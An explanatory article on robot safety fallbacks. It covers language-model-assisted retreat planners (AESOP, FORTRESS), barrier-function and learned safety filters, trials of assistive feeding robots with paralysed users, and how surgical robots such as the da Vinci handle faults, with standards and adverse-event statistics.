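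These detectors predict whether the robot will complete its task, not whether it will hurt someone. One of SAFE's real-world tasks was to pick up a knife and put it on a plate. A run that ended with the knife on the plate counted as a success, however close the blade might have come to a person's hand. A detector that learns from such labels isn't trained to raise an alarm about the blade, so the robot still needs a separate protective stop that triggers when people come too close.

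Even after a timely alarm, the robot still has to decide what to do next. FORTRESS, a planner that chooses where to retreat, is meant to solve this problem.

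## FORTRESS, a planner that chooses where to retreat

An alarm helps only if the robot has something safe to do next. A factory arm can usually stop where it is, and Digit can sit down. But a drone above a burning building cannot switch off its rotors, and a home robot carrying hot oil should not stop in a doorway with a child beside it. The drone and the home robot each need a safe place to go and a safe route there.

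Designers can prepare retreats in advance, but they cannot know which roof will be on fire or where a child will be standing. A large language or vision-language model can often tell from a description or a camera image, but it may take several seconds to answer. A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second covers 10 metres in four seconds.

Researchers at Stanford University and NVIDIA have tried two ways to deal with the delay. Their 2024 system, AESOP, called a language model after the alarm and kept the robot's options available until the answer arrived. FORTRESS, from 2025, calls the large models before anything goes wrong, so only faster calculations remain after the alarm.

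### Keeping every retreat within reach

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes how AESOP works:

1. A small, fast model turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with lists from earlier trouble-free operation. If nothing similar turns up, it raises an alarm.
2. A slower language model then decides whether the robot can carry on or should go to one of its prepared retreats.
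3. Until the answer arrives, the controller moves the robot in a way that keeps all those retreats reachable.

To do this, the controller plans a separate path to each retreat but makes all the paths begin with the same movements. These must last as long as the language model might take to answer. If the model needs up to two seconds and the controller takes ten steps a second, the first 20 steps of every path must be identical.

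Suppose a delivery robot is moving along a corridor at 1 metre per second and cannot reverse because there are people behind it. It can retreat into an alcove 1.5 metres ahead or one 3 metres ahead. At its current speed, it would travel 2 metres in two seconds and pass the first alcove before the answer came, so the 20 shared steps have to slow it down. If it brakes steadily to a halt over the two seconds, it travels 1 metre and can still enter either alcove.

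The researchers simulated 500 flights of a delivery drone with four possible landing areas. A danger appeared at a random moment in each flight, and the language model had 1.5 seconds, or 15 shared steps, to choose a landing area. In every flight, AESOP reached the area that the model chose. A planner that kept retreats available but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23 per cent of flights, and one that planned a retreat only after the model answered succeeded in 15 per cent.

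These figures do not show whether the model chose well. In a separate test on written scenes for an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a retreat in 89 per cent of the dangerous situations and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It made no mistakes on an easier, text-only set about a warehouse robot, with hazards such as a leaking bleach bottle on a conveyor belt.

Sinha and colleagues proved that AESOP always reaches the chosen retreat in time if four conditions hold. The controller's model of the robot's motion must be accurate, at least one retreat must be reachable at the start, the robot must be able to stay safely in each retreat, and the answer must arrive within the allowed time.

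Flights with a real drone showed how these conditions can fail. GPT-3.5-Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average to answer, and the team allowed 4.3 seconds, enough for 95 per cent of 500 trial queries. About one answer in 20 could therefore come too late, although none did in the flights. The motion model also left out the extra lift a drone gets close to a surface, and this lift pushed the drone upwards as it tried to land.

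The drone still responded correctly to the situations the team staged. It diverted to a second landing box when another drone occupied the first, and hovered in a holding area when both were occupied. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, but the language model classified the keyboard as harmless and the drone landed as planned.

### Preparing the answer before the alarm

AESOP depended on retreats that engineers had defined by hand, and it did not check whether the path to a retreat passed a new kind of hazard. As Ganai, Sinha and colleagues explain in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), FORTRESS looks for retreats in camera images and plans a path around hazards. Slow models prepare two things during normal work, or before it starts:

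- **Places to retreat to.** Engineers write general descriptions, such as "empty flat roofs". A vision-language model called Molmo marks matching places in the camera image, and depth measurements turn the marks into positions in space.
- **Possible failures.** A reasoning model receives a description or picture of the surroundings and lists dangers in a few words each, such as "High Temperature" or "Worker Injury".

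FORTRESS then needs a quick way to match what the robot encounters with the listed dangers. Like RoboSafe, it compares lists of numbers, which an embedding model produces from text. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. For each danger, FORTRESS sets a threshold Δ using descriptions of scenes the robot has already handled safely. It then scores a position x like this:

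θ(x) = Δ − D(x)

Here D(x) is the distance between the name of the danger and a description of the objects near x. If θ is above zero, FORTRESS treats the position as unsafe.

In an example with invented numbers, 95 of 100 safe descriptions are at least 0.60 away from "Worker Injury", so the threshold is 0.60. A person standing on a ladder is only 0.45 away, which gives a θ of 0.15, so the robot must keep clear. A paint can is 0.72 away, which gives a θ of −0.12, so the robot may pass it. In a real test, FORTRESS similarly accepted a person and a ladder separately but flagged a person on a ladder, whom the robot might knock down.

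This threshold lets 5 per cent of the safe descriptions trigger a false alarm for each danger. With ten dangers on the list, the combined rate could in principle reach 50 per cent, so a longer list can make the robot too cautious. In the team's tests, however, accuracy generally improved or held steady as reasoning models listed up to 50 dangers.

When a runtime monitor raises an alarm, FORTRESS plans the retreat:

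1. It loads the stored retreat positions.
2. It extends branching paths from the robot's position in random directions and discards any branch that enters an unsafe area.
3. If it finds no safe path to one retreat, it tries another, and then another kind of retreat. It can also record which hazards blocked the way.
4. A controller steers the robot along the chosen path.

The team proved that the robot will keep the required distance from hazards if the planner allows for steering errors. For example, if a drone must stay 1.5 metres from a fire and can drift 10 centimetres off its path, the planned points must be more than 1.6 metres away. They must also be close together, because a straight line between two safe points can pass nearer to the fire than either point. The proof covers only hazards that FORTRESS has recognised and located correctly.

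### Safety filters: barrier functions and reachability

FORTRESS takes over after an alarm, while a safety filter runs all the time. The filter checks each command before the robot carries it out and replaces any that would lead to danger. Engineers build such filters mainly from control barrier functions or reachability analysis.

A control barrier function, h, measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter accepts a command only if:

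h(next step) ≥ (1 − α) × h(now)

In other words, one step may use up no more than a fraction α of the remaining margin. Suppose a robot approaches a wall and must stay at least 20 centimetres away, so h is its distance from the wall minus 0.2 metres. If it takes ten steps a second and α is 0.1, the rule gives these speed limits:

| Distance to the wall | Margin h | Most it may advance in one step | Speed limit |
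|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.8 m | 8 cm | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.4 m | 4 cm | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.1 m | 1 cm | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter leaves a slower command unchanged. If the task software commands a higher speed, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies the rule. The factory controller that Parma and colleagues tested on a UR10e arm also uses barrier functions.

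The proof that the robot never comes closer than 20 centimetres depends on the model and the sensors being accurate. A robot that starts at 0.8 metres per second must brake at about 0.8 metres per second squared to stay within the limits, which may be impossible on a wet floor. If its sensor overestimates the distance by 30 centimetres, the robot can hit the wall while the calculated margin is still positive. If the sensor does not detect a glass wall, the filter cannot calculate a margin for it.

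Reachability analysis finds the states from which the robot can still avoid failure, even under the worst disturbances its designers allowed for. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs half a metre to stop, so it can still avoid hitting a wall 60 centimetres ahead but not one 40 centimetres ahead. A filter can let the task software drive until the robot is about to leave the recoverable states, then take over, as in the Simplex architecture.

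The full calculation quickly becomes too large. An arm with six joints has a position and a speed for each joint, and dividing each of these 12 quantities into 100 values gives 10²⁴ combinations. Engineers therefore approximate the result or look only a short time ahead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a system that looks a short time ahead and passes control from a learned controller to a safety controller when it detects danger.

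Ganai and colleagues point out that both kinds of filter need a precise model of the surroundings and an explicit definition of failure, which engineers often lack outside controlled places. FORTRESS gets its definitions of failure from language models. Like reachability methods, it aims to reach a goal while limiting the worst danger along the way, but it looks for a single path instead of calculating every state from which the robot could escape. Its random search can therefore miss a safe path.

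### Tests on rooftops and in a construction room

The team tested hazard recognition and retreat planning mostly in separate experiments. The accuracy figures in the table come from whichever embedding model did best in each test.

| Test | What was new to the system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written scenes for boats | Dangerous combinations of objects and conditions | 97% balanced accuracy |
| Written scenes for road vehicles | The same | 90% balanced accuracy |
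| ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction | A person on a ladder, cables, caution tape and a chemical spill | Flagged 82% of hazards and 2% of safe scenes |
| Simulated drone over a city | Roofs with people, fire engines, cars and traffic cones | Safe retreat planned in over 90% of cases |
| Real drone | Three hazardous roofs and two safe ones | Landed on a safe roof in a demonstration |

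The best embedding model changed from test to test. On the ANYmal data, Qwen2 reached 90 per cent balanced accuracy and Voyage AI's model 73 per cent, but on the boat scenes Voyage AI's model scored 97 per cent and Qwen2 only 72 per cent. Someone installing FORTRESS in a new building would not know in advance which model to choose.

On the ANYmal data, FORTRESS also missed more hazards (18 per cent) than some slower models that the team questioned directly, such as OpenAI's o3-mini (5 per cent) and o4-mini (none). However, o3-mini wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the safe scenes and o4-mini 30 per cent, and both took about three seconds to answer, while FORTRESS checked a scene in 0.011 seconds. The experiment measured only whether the system recognised hazards, not whether the robot could retreat from them.

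For the simulated drone, the team adapted two earlier methods, AESOP and Safe-Lang, and gave both the retreat positions that Molmo had found. The AESOP version kept 2 metres from every object, regardless of what it was, and planned paths close to a fire engine and a rooftop party. Safe-Lang normally relies on a person to name the hazards. The team's version instead stayed 4 metres from every object it detected, so it often found no path.

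FORTRESS stayed 2 metres from ordinary objects and 4 metres from dangerous ones. It failed to find a safe path only when there were hazards on every roof. But each trial began with the alarm already raised, so the results do not show whether a calibrated monitor such as SAFE would have raised it in time.

The real drone had five roofs to choose from. One was on fire, one had a ladder and caution tape, and one had two parked vehicles. The drone landed on the fourth, a roof garden, rather than the fifth, which was empty. A motion-capture system in the test area tracked the drone's position, but a robot in an ordinary building would have to determine its own.

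On the drone, Molmo took 5.8 seconds to find retreats, the reasoning models took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds to list dangers, and setting the thresholds took another 4 to 5 seconds. These steps all ran before the alarm. After the alarm, the planner took 1.28 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.55 seconds.

A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels more than a metre while the planner works, although Ganai and colleagues describe the planning as real time. Their proof assumes a finished path, so something else has to keep the robot safe until the path is ready. Shared opening moves like AESOP's could do this. At ten steps a second, 13 shared steps would cover the average planning time, and slower plans would need more.

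These tests mainly involved unfamiliar objects and places. The team tested moving hazards in only one small simulation, where a skydiver and a box fell towards the robot's chosen landing place. FORTRESS replanned as they fell and sent the robot to a building instead. The researchers leave wind, changing floor grip and robots that are already failing to future work. Failing robots matter because one with a jammed wheel, for example, may be unable to make a retreat that a working robot could.

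### Choosing a fallback for a battery-recycling robot

The choice of fallback can affect the result more than the rule that triggers it. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, using a simulated factory cell. A metal object close to both terminals of a battery at once can short-circuit it. The robot, controlled by a learned policy called OpenVLA, carried objects past the terminals. A filter predicted three steps ahead and rejected movements that would bring an object too close.

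The researchers compared four responses to a rejected movement: holding still, retreating from the terminals, trying a fixed set of alternative movements, and using a barrier function to find the smallest safe correction. Each comparison used 192 matched runs. Holding still reduced task success by 28 to 30 percentage points compared with retreating and was no safer. The two methods that changed the policy's command as little as possible were considerably less safe than retreating.

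By contrast, three rules for triggering the filter gave nearly the same balance of safety and success once the team had adjusted the rules' margins. The filter used exact distances from the simulator. Retreating still worked when the team added errors to those distances, although a wrong estimate of the carried object's size did more harm than larger errors in the terminals' positions.

A retreat can also require some skill. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose way becomes blocked while it is carrying a mug. The robot can put the mug down if a suitable surface is within reach. Before continuing, it has to check that the area is clear, the mug is stable and the task still makes sense.

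*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a fixed order of fallbacks for when no proposed action is safe. The robot first tries to stop, then to reverse to its last safe position, then to make a new plan. If all of these fail, it calls a human. This order assumes that engineers have verified a safe stop for every state the robot may enter, which fails for a robot holding hot oil over a child. The paper also recommends reporting how often a robot uses each fallback alongside its collision rate, since a robot can avoid collisions by stopping constantly.

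### Filters that learn from camera images

Engineers can write a barrier function for the distance to a wall, but they would struggle to write one for spilling soup or pulling a sleeve over a stiff arm. Many recent filters therefore learn a world model, which predicts how a scene will change after each action, and use it to estimate whether the robot can still avoid failure. In their survey of robots that handle objects, Kim and colleagues say such learned filters help with liquids and other contact tasks but lack strict guarantees.

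The filter can be wrong in the same way as the predictions it uses. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) tested filters on a simulated block-pouring task, after training the world model on about 3,000 successful and failed attempts. An ordinary learned filter relied on optimistic predictions and intervened too late. The paper's filter accounts for possible harmful errors in the predictions. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing predictions with what happens during the task and making the filter more cautious when they differ.

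Making a safety filter more cautious does not help if the world model has discarded the information the filter needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a filter can distinguish only what the model has kept from the image. If the model represents a steaming cup and a cold one in the same way, the filter must restrict both or allow both.

Other designs address unfamiliar situations and new rules. *SEVI* (2026) hands control to a learned recovery policy when a proposed movement looks risky or when the filter has too little data to judge it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains a filter that accepts safety rules in plain language, so a user could in principle add a rule about a new hazard without retraining it, provided the filter can recognise the hazard in the image.

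In one test on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) compared filters that used a camera, a laser scanner or both to steer the robot around a bin with a radius of about 25 centimetres. An external computer ran the filter and sent commands to the robot's walking controller. The bin did not move, so the test does not show how the filter would respond to a person stepping into the robot's path.

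Ganai and colleagues did not test FORTRESS in a home, a working factory or a hospital, and the battery, pouring and bin experiments do not show how it would perform in those places. A home trial would need to measure how often the robot puts a hot pan down safely after an alarm, how long this takes, and how often it has to call someone for help. A hospital trial would also have to include patients who cannot move out of the robot's way.

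## A feeding robot for people who cannot reach a stop button

Someone paralysed from the neck down cannot move away from a robot arm or press a stop button by hand. A feeding robot has to bring a fork to that person's mouth dozens of times in a meal, so designers cannot rely on a protective distance. They have to limit how hard the arm can push and provide a stop control that the person can operate.

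In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025) describe a robot they built, mainly at the University of Washington, to feed people who cannot reach a stop button. Its six-jointed Kinova arm has a camera on the wrist and holds a metal fork attached to a force sensor. The arm can be mounted on a wheelchair, a hospital table or a tripod. The user controls it through a web app on a phone, tablet or laptop, by touch, voice or a joystick held in the mouth.

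Two men with spinal cord injuries, Tyler Schrenk and Jonathan Ko, helped design the system. Schrenk and the team listed what could go wrong during a meal, such as a cough, a dropped bite or a phone that stops working. Schrenk died in 2023, before a planned trial in his home, and Ko continued the work.

### Force limits, a watchdog and a button

The arm makes a protective stop if the force on the fork exceeds a limit that depends on the task. The limit is 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple, when the fork approaches the face, up to 50 newtons when it pierces food, and 4 newtons at other times.

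Nanavati and colleagues point out that these limits are far below the maximum forces in the standard for industrial arms that touch people. But a fork concentrates force, so if the tines press on 1 square millimetre of skin, 1 newton produces the same pressure as 100 newtons spread over a square centimetre. The limits also restrict only how hard the arm pushes, not the force of the user's head if it jerks forward onto a stationary fork.

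The robot has a watchdog, a program that checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and stop button are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. If everything is in order, it sends an "all clear" message. The arm stops if no such message arrives for half a second, so it also stops if the watchdog crashes.

The fork approaches the mouth at up to 12 centimetres per second, so it could travel 6 centimetres in the half-second before the stop begins. Barrett's *WAM Safety Features and Cautions* describes a research arm that shuts down after 16 milliseconds without communication. The fork would move about 2 millimetres in that time. A longer timeout avoids needless stops when a wireless message is late. The delay should matter less when the watchdog is running and detects the problem itself, because the software then shuts down the arm's controllers immediately, according to *An Adaptable,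 Safe, and Portable Robot-Assisted Feeding System* (Gordon, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024).

The emergency stop is a standard accessibility button mounted where the user can press it, for example beside the head. People who cannot move their heads could not trigger it themselves, so Gordon and colleagues had a researcher sit beside the robot with a switch that cut its power.

In the public code, Personal Robotics Lab's *ada_feeding*, the watchdog does not give the all-clear after startup until someone has pressed the button once, which shows that the button works. However, the signal reaches the laptop through its audio input, and according to the instructions, another program using the microphone can prevent the watchdog from recognising the press. A developer setting also lets the software run without a button, so anyone installing the robot for a user must check that this setting is off.

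When something goes wrong, the app lets users pause the arm, send it back, retry the movement or steer it directly.

### A cough between plate and mouth

The table follows one bite with the default settings, in which the robot waits for the user's instruction between stages.

| Stage | Force limit | If the user coughs or turns away |
|---|---|---|
| The user selects a piece of food on the camera image | Arm still | The robot waits |
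| The fork pierces the food and lifts it | Up to 50 N | The arm continues, away from the face |
| The arm holds the food in a resting position | Arm still | The robot waits |
| The arm moves to where its camera can see the face | 4 N | The camera may not find a face that has turned away |
| The fork moves in a straight line to the mouth | 1 N | The arm continues unless it meets an obstacle, exceeds the force limit or receives a stop command |
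| The user eats from the stationary fork | Arm still | The fork stays in front of the face until the user sends it back |

The approach to the mouth is the most dangerous stage. The robot has no cough detector, and it locates the mouth before the fork starts moving. If the user then turns away, the fork may touch a cheek, and the force limit should stop it. The camera's map of obstacles can also trigger a stop. When one participant leaned forward to meet the fork, the software registered an obstacle and stopped the arm slightly early.

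Users can set the robot to continue automatically at some stages. With that setting on, the robot starts moving the fork as soon as the camera detects a face at the expected distance, even if the person is coughing.

A coughing user may be unable to pause the arm through the app. Voice control does not work while someone is chewing or coughing. Ko's joystick requires him to suck air through a straw, which could make him choke if he had food in his mouth. The button beside the head is the better control if the user can still hit it while coughing.

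Pressing the stop button leaves the fork wherever it stopped, possibly a few centimetres from the face. Withdrawing the arm would be safer, but the user has to request that separately in the app. In the tests, researchers had to restart the software after an emergency stop before the user could do this.

### Six meals on campus

Five people aged 42 to 62 each used the robot to eat a meal of their choice in an office or conference room, and Ko used it to eat one in a cafeteria. Four of the five had spinal cord injuries and one had arthrogryposis, a condition that stiffens the joints.

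| User | Food picked up | Typical time per bite | Problems the user solved | Researcher interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 15 of 19 attempts | 2 min 26 s | 8 | 1 |
| P2 | 24 of 37 | 1 min 10 s | 2 | 10 |
| P3 | 31 of 45 | 1 min 0 s | 7 | 7 |
| P4 | 30 of 34 | 1 min 10 s | 22 | 3 |
| P5 | 23 of 29 | 1 min 15 s | 5 | 1 |
| Ko | 14 of 18 | 1 min 41 s | 3 | 2 |

Overall, the robot picked up food in 75 per cent of attempts. The University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) rounds this up to about 80 per cent, the rate that users in an earlier study considered good enough. The fork stopped where the user could eat from it in 94 per cent of approaches for P1 and in every approach for the others. Four of the five participants, and Ko, said they had felt confident that they would stay safe.

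Users solved 47 problems through the app, which supports the team's decision to give them so much control. But researchers still intervened 24 times, or about once every six bites. The team's detailed log shows how the protective layers performed:

- **A button that did not respond.** During P3's meal, the arm made an unexpectedly large swing. A researcher pressed the emergency stop button and nothing happened, so a colleague shut down the software. In the next meal the arm made another large swing, and this time Ko pressed the button and the arm stopped at once. The team then replaced a worn adapter.
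- **A fork that came back.** P1 pressed "back" to send the fork away from his face. The arm withdrew, found his face again and returned, because automatic continuation was on.
- **A force limit that trapped the arm.** The fork missed a piece of food and ended up pressing on the plate. The force was above the limit, so the software cancelled every further movement, including the one that would have lifted the fork. Researchers had to raise the arm by hand.
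- **Lost signals.** The force sensor repeatedly lost its wireless connection during P4's meal, and the arm stopped each time, as intended. It resumed without help from the researchers.

The team corrected the automatic return and made the arm rise 1 centimetre if a movement failed while it was picking up food, which solves the problem at the plate. But an arm pressing on a person's face might get stuck in the same way, and a user with little neck movement could not pull back. The UR10e factory arm avoids this by backing off after it exceeds its force limit.

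To prevent large swings, the team set the software to reject any path on which the joints turned too far. At the next meal, the only path the software could find in time exceeded the new limit, so a researcher had to relax the limit and restart the software. The team had also made most of the arm's movements 66 per cent faster after P1's meal. Because of these changes, no more than three people used the same version of the robot, so the six meals are not repeated tests of one design.

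### Five days in Ko's home

Ko then used the robot at home for two meals a day over five days, sometimes in his wheelchair and sometimes in bed. He fed himself all ten meals. The robot picked up at least 80 per cent of the bites by itself in five meals, and brought at least 80 per cent to his mouth by itself in six. In the other meals, Ko steered the arm more.

Several differences between the home and the campus rooms affected the safety equipment. Lamps and windows produced glare and shadows, and the software misidentified reflections on Ko's forehead as faces until a caregiver put a cap on him. A laptop and the mouth joystick left the arm little room to move. The camera's mounting had also been damaged on the way, and even a small error in the camera's angle could move the fork 5 millimetres off centre.

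When face detection was unreliable, Ko did not want the arm to approach by itself, because it might come near his eyes. He chose a new resting position from which he could press one button to move a single joint and swing the fork to his mouth. The team had not planned this fallback. The force limits and the watchdog stayed in place, but Ko had to do the aiming, which would not suit a user who sees poorly or tires easily.

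Ko managed to eat while watching television, but he could not eat while working because he had to watch the robot. None of the settings he tried made the fork approach from below his eyes. Nanavati and colleagues list the fork's approach as a problem for future work.

### Forks that bend or break

*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer robot from Cornell University that also gives drinks and wipes the user's mouth. The robot can put food inside the mouth of someone who cannot lean forward. A low force limit would help little there, since the fork is supposed to touch the mouth. Instead, the arm uses compliant control, which makes it yield when something pushes it, and follows the user's head throughout the movement.

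The standard fork is silicone, and its holder has a weak point that breaks under excessive force, leaving only the soft tip in the mouth. This protects the user even if the software fails or their head jerks forward. But one of FEAST's two home testers, who could lean forward, ate every meal with a metal fork. By default, FEAST stops outside the mouth. In this mode it locates the head only once, before moving, so a cough or a turn of the head poses much the same problem as on the Washington robot.

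FEAST has separate emergency stop buttons for the user and a researcher. Its watchdog monitors the sensors and both buttons. The robot goes into a safe state if the camera detects a head outside the expected area, such as a caregiver's head behind the user.

Users can also change the robot's behaviour in plain language. GPT-4o turns a request into new settings, and a separate check rejects any outside a fixed range. The check rejected a request to bring the mouth wiper within 3 centimetres of the face. GPT-4o still handled some requests within the allowed range incorrectly. For example, it also applied an instruction about drinks to food and wiping.

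Over five days, the two users ate six meals at home with FEAST. Averaged across the meals with solid food, the robot picked up food in 89 per cent of attempts and delivered it in 93 per cent. Researchers intervened 18 times. In one case they reduced the minimum distance from the mouth from 7 to 6 centimetres because a user could not reach the fork.

The arm also fell twice, once after giving a drink and once during another meal, which the team then abandoned. Jenamani and colleagues suspected a voltage drop and retested the system before continuing. If they were right, a switch that cuts the power, like the one Gordon and colleagues used, might also make an arm fall, possibly onto the user.

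*Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) describes a robot that uses compliant control during feeding and stops when forces exceed set limits. Five people tested it in each of two tasks, feeding and preparing a meal, and rated how safe it felt. Because of the danger, the researchers sensibly did not test the version without behavioural constraints when the robot used sharp tools, so the trial could not measure how much the constraints reduced the risk in that task.

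### From 137 bites to daily use

Small trials are useful for finding design faults because a fault only has to appear once. P1's meal was enough to show that the fork could return after he had sent it away. Ko's week at home also showed that a determined user can work around problems the designers did not foresee.

Tests with only a few users cannot show that serious injuries are rare. The team's log of the campus meals covers 137 bites and includes no injuries. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 2.2 per cent per bite, or more than one injury a day for someone who takes 75 bites a day. It would take about 82,000 bites without an injury to show that such a person would be hurt less than once a year. That calculation also treats the bites as independent, although many bites by one person reveal little about how well the robot would work for someone else.

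The campus log also records no coughs during an approach, so the response to that hazard remains untested. Researchers could test it safely by having volunteers cough or turn away while the arm carries a soft, blunt fork. They would also need to include people with frequent muscle spasms and people who did not help design the robot.

Nanavati and colleagues want future home trials to run without researchers in the room, because having researchers there changes how people use the robot. Ko, for example, felt he could not leave a plate out all day and take a bite every half hour while the team waited. But when the button failed during P3's meal, a researcher stopped the arm. A trial without researchers would need another dependable way to stop the arm, especially for a user who cannot press a button.

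## Surgical robots, where stopping can also harm

A feeding robot that stops unexpectedly may leave a fork in front of someone's face. A surgical robot may stop with its gripper closed around an artery in an anaesthetised patient who cannot react. An event harmless outside the body can be fatal inside it, as Chinzei (2019) notes in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77*.

The best-known surgical robots assist with keyhole surgery, in which long, thin instruments enter the body through small cuts. The surgeon sits at a console and moves two handles, and the robot's arms copy the movements inside the patient. If the robot stops, the surgical team can leave the instruments where they are, take them out, or finish the operation by hand.

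Holding the instruments still makes sense if a gripper is clamping a bleeding vessel and the fault will soon clear. But an instrument held rigidly in place can pull on tissue that moves with each breath. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two gallbladder removals on live pigs in which the animals' breathing and a slight drift of the robot's base shifted the points where the instruments entered the body.

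Taking the instruments out makes room for other tools, but pulling out a closed gripper can tear the tissue it holds, so someone has to open it first. If the gripper was clamping a vessel, opening it may restart the bleeding.

Surgeons use the term "conversion" for switching from robotic to manual surgery. After conversion, the operation no longer depends on the robot, but Intuitive's *Important safety information* warns that switching can mean a longer operation, more time under anaesthesia and more complications.

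The best choice depends on what each instrument is holding and how the patient is doing. A fallback planner such as FORTRESS would need that information to choose a retreat. The da Vinci, Intuitive's teleoperated robot, leaves the decision to the surgical team.

### How a da Vinci handles faults

A draft manual from Intuitive Surgical (2014) covers the da Vinci Si, an older model. Staff can clear a recoverable fault from a touchscreen, but a non-recoverable one requires a restart.

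| Event | What the robot does | What the team does next |
|---|---|---|
| Someone presses the emergency stop button | Stops following the surgeon's controls; instruments and camera hold their last commanded position | Presses "Recover" to resume |
| Someone unplugs the cart that carries the arms | Reports a recoverable fault and offers basic functions on battery power | Clears the fault and removes the instruments safely |
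| The robot detects a non-recoverable fault | Displays a fault number | Removes the instruments and restarts the robot |
| Someone presses the emergency power-off button on the cart | Loses all power to the cart, which counts as a non-recoverable fault | Removes the instruments and restarts the robot |

After an emergency stop, the da Vinci's instruments stay in place. By contrast, an AgiBot X2 collapses, and many factory arms lose motor power after braking. The da Vinci's closed grippers also stay closed, but their grip may weaken, so a surgeon who presses the button while clamping a vessel still has to watch for bleeding.

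A restart during an operation takes several steps:

1. Staff take out every instrument, but can leave the camera in. If a gripper is holding tissue and the surgeon cannot open it from the console, they open it by hand with a release tool.
2. They switch the robot off, wait several seconds for it to shut down, and switch it on again.
3. If the restart succeeds, they put the instruments back.

Turning the release tool too far or the wrong way can move the instrument. If the robot has no fault, staff must press the emergency stop before using the tool.

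When removing an instrument would endanger the patient, Intuitive Surgical tells staff to watch the arm closely during the restart to make sure it doesn't move. Meanwhile, the surgeon's viewer and the touchscreen temporarily lose video, so the team may not be able to see the instrument's tip.

Some faults affect only one arm. A safety notice from Intuitive Surgical describes a faulty batch of position sensors. Each joint has two sensors, and the robot compares their readings, much as factory arms use two safety channels. When a sensor failed, the robot reported a recoverable fault. If the fault kept returning, the team had to disable that arm, then either continue with the other three, abandon the operation or convert to another surgical method.

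A console fault can force a surgeon to stop using the robot. ECRI's *Intuitive—da Vinci Si and Xi Surgical System Surgeon Side Consoles* (2017) reports that a failing circuit board could make the console unusable. Intuitive had received no reports of injuries or deaths from the problem.

### What IEC 80601-2-77 requires

In 2019, the International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 80601-2-77, the first international safety standard specifically for surgical robots. The standard sets two requirements for what it calls essential performance (IEC, 2019). There must be no unacceptable risk if the information needed for surgery deteriorates, for example because the camera picture fails, or if the robot's control of an instrument's movement deteriorates.

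These requirements allow the robot to fail, as long as the failure does not create an unacceptable risk. The manufacturer has to work out how to ensure this for its own robot and the operations the robot performs.

The IEC defines a protective stop more broadly than factory engineers usually do. Either a person or the robot can trigger one, and the stop can also switch off the energy supplied to an instrument. This matters because an electrically heated blade can keep burning tissue after it stops moving.

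The standard also covers who watches the robot. A surgeon looking at the camera picture cannot see the arms moving outside the patient. According to Chinzei, who led the project and wrote from its draft, an assistant or nurse may therefore watch for danger there and react to it. Operators of teleoperated robots must monitor the movement continuously, and the robot must stop quickly when they command it to.

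The standard's advisory annexes give equations for stopping performance and compare the emergency stop with the protective stop. But the standard has no test methods for an instrument's accuracy and no specific requirements for robots with some autonomy. Chinzei explains that the field needed more experience before making such requirements compulsory. A revision, IEC (2026), is in draft.

### Reports from 14 years of use

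The largest study of what goes wrong in robotic surgery is now old. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) used software to analyse reports sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2000 and 2013, and checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports, including 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of device malfunctions. Surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the United States in the same period.

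The table shows the main kinds of malfunction. Some reports belong to more than one row, and the last row also includes reports that fit no other row.

| Problem | Reports | Conversions | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System errors | 536 | 330 | 23 | 1 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 145 | 18 | 0 |
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 38 | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical sparks or damaged instrument covers | 1,111 | 18 | 193 | 0 |
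| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 93 | 52 | 2 |
| All reports | 10,624 | 780 | 1,391 | 144 |

System errors are cases in which the robot's safety mechanisms detected a problem and required a restart or an end to the robotic procedure. They made up only 5 per cent of the reports but led to 42 per cent of the conversions and 231 of the 334 restarts.

About 4.3 per cent of the system-error reports, in which the robot stopped itself, recorded an injury, compared with 4.8 per cent of the reports of unintended operation. The comparison is rough because "unintended operation" also covers instruments that would not work at all. Neither figure shows that the malfunction caused the injury.

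One heart or chest operation shows how a stop can lead to harm. An electronic part failed, causing a non-recoverable error that the robot detected. The surgeon chose to operate the camera by hand instead of converting to another surgical technique. The operation became very long, the carbon dioxide that holds the body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues also blame inadequate training in how to deal with such errors.

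Most of the deaths cannot be clearly attributed to the robot. Of the 86 death reports from 2000 to 2012 that the researchers read, half attributed the death to the inherent risks of surgery, and almost a third gave little or no explanation. However, 62 per cent of the 410 injury reports involved a malfunction.

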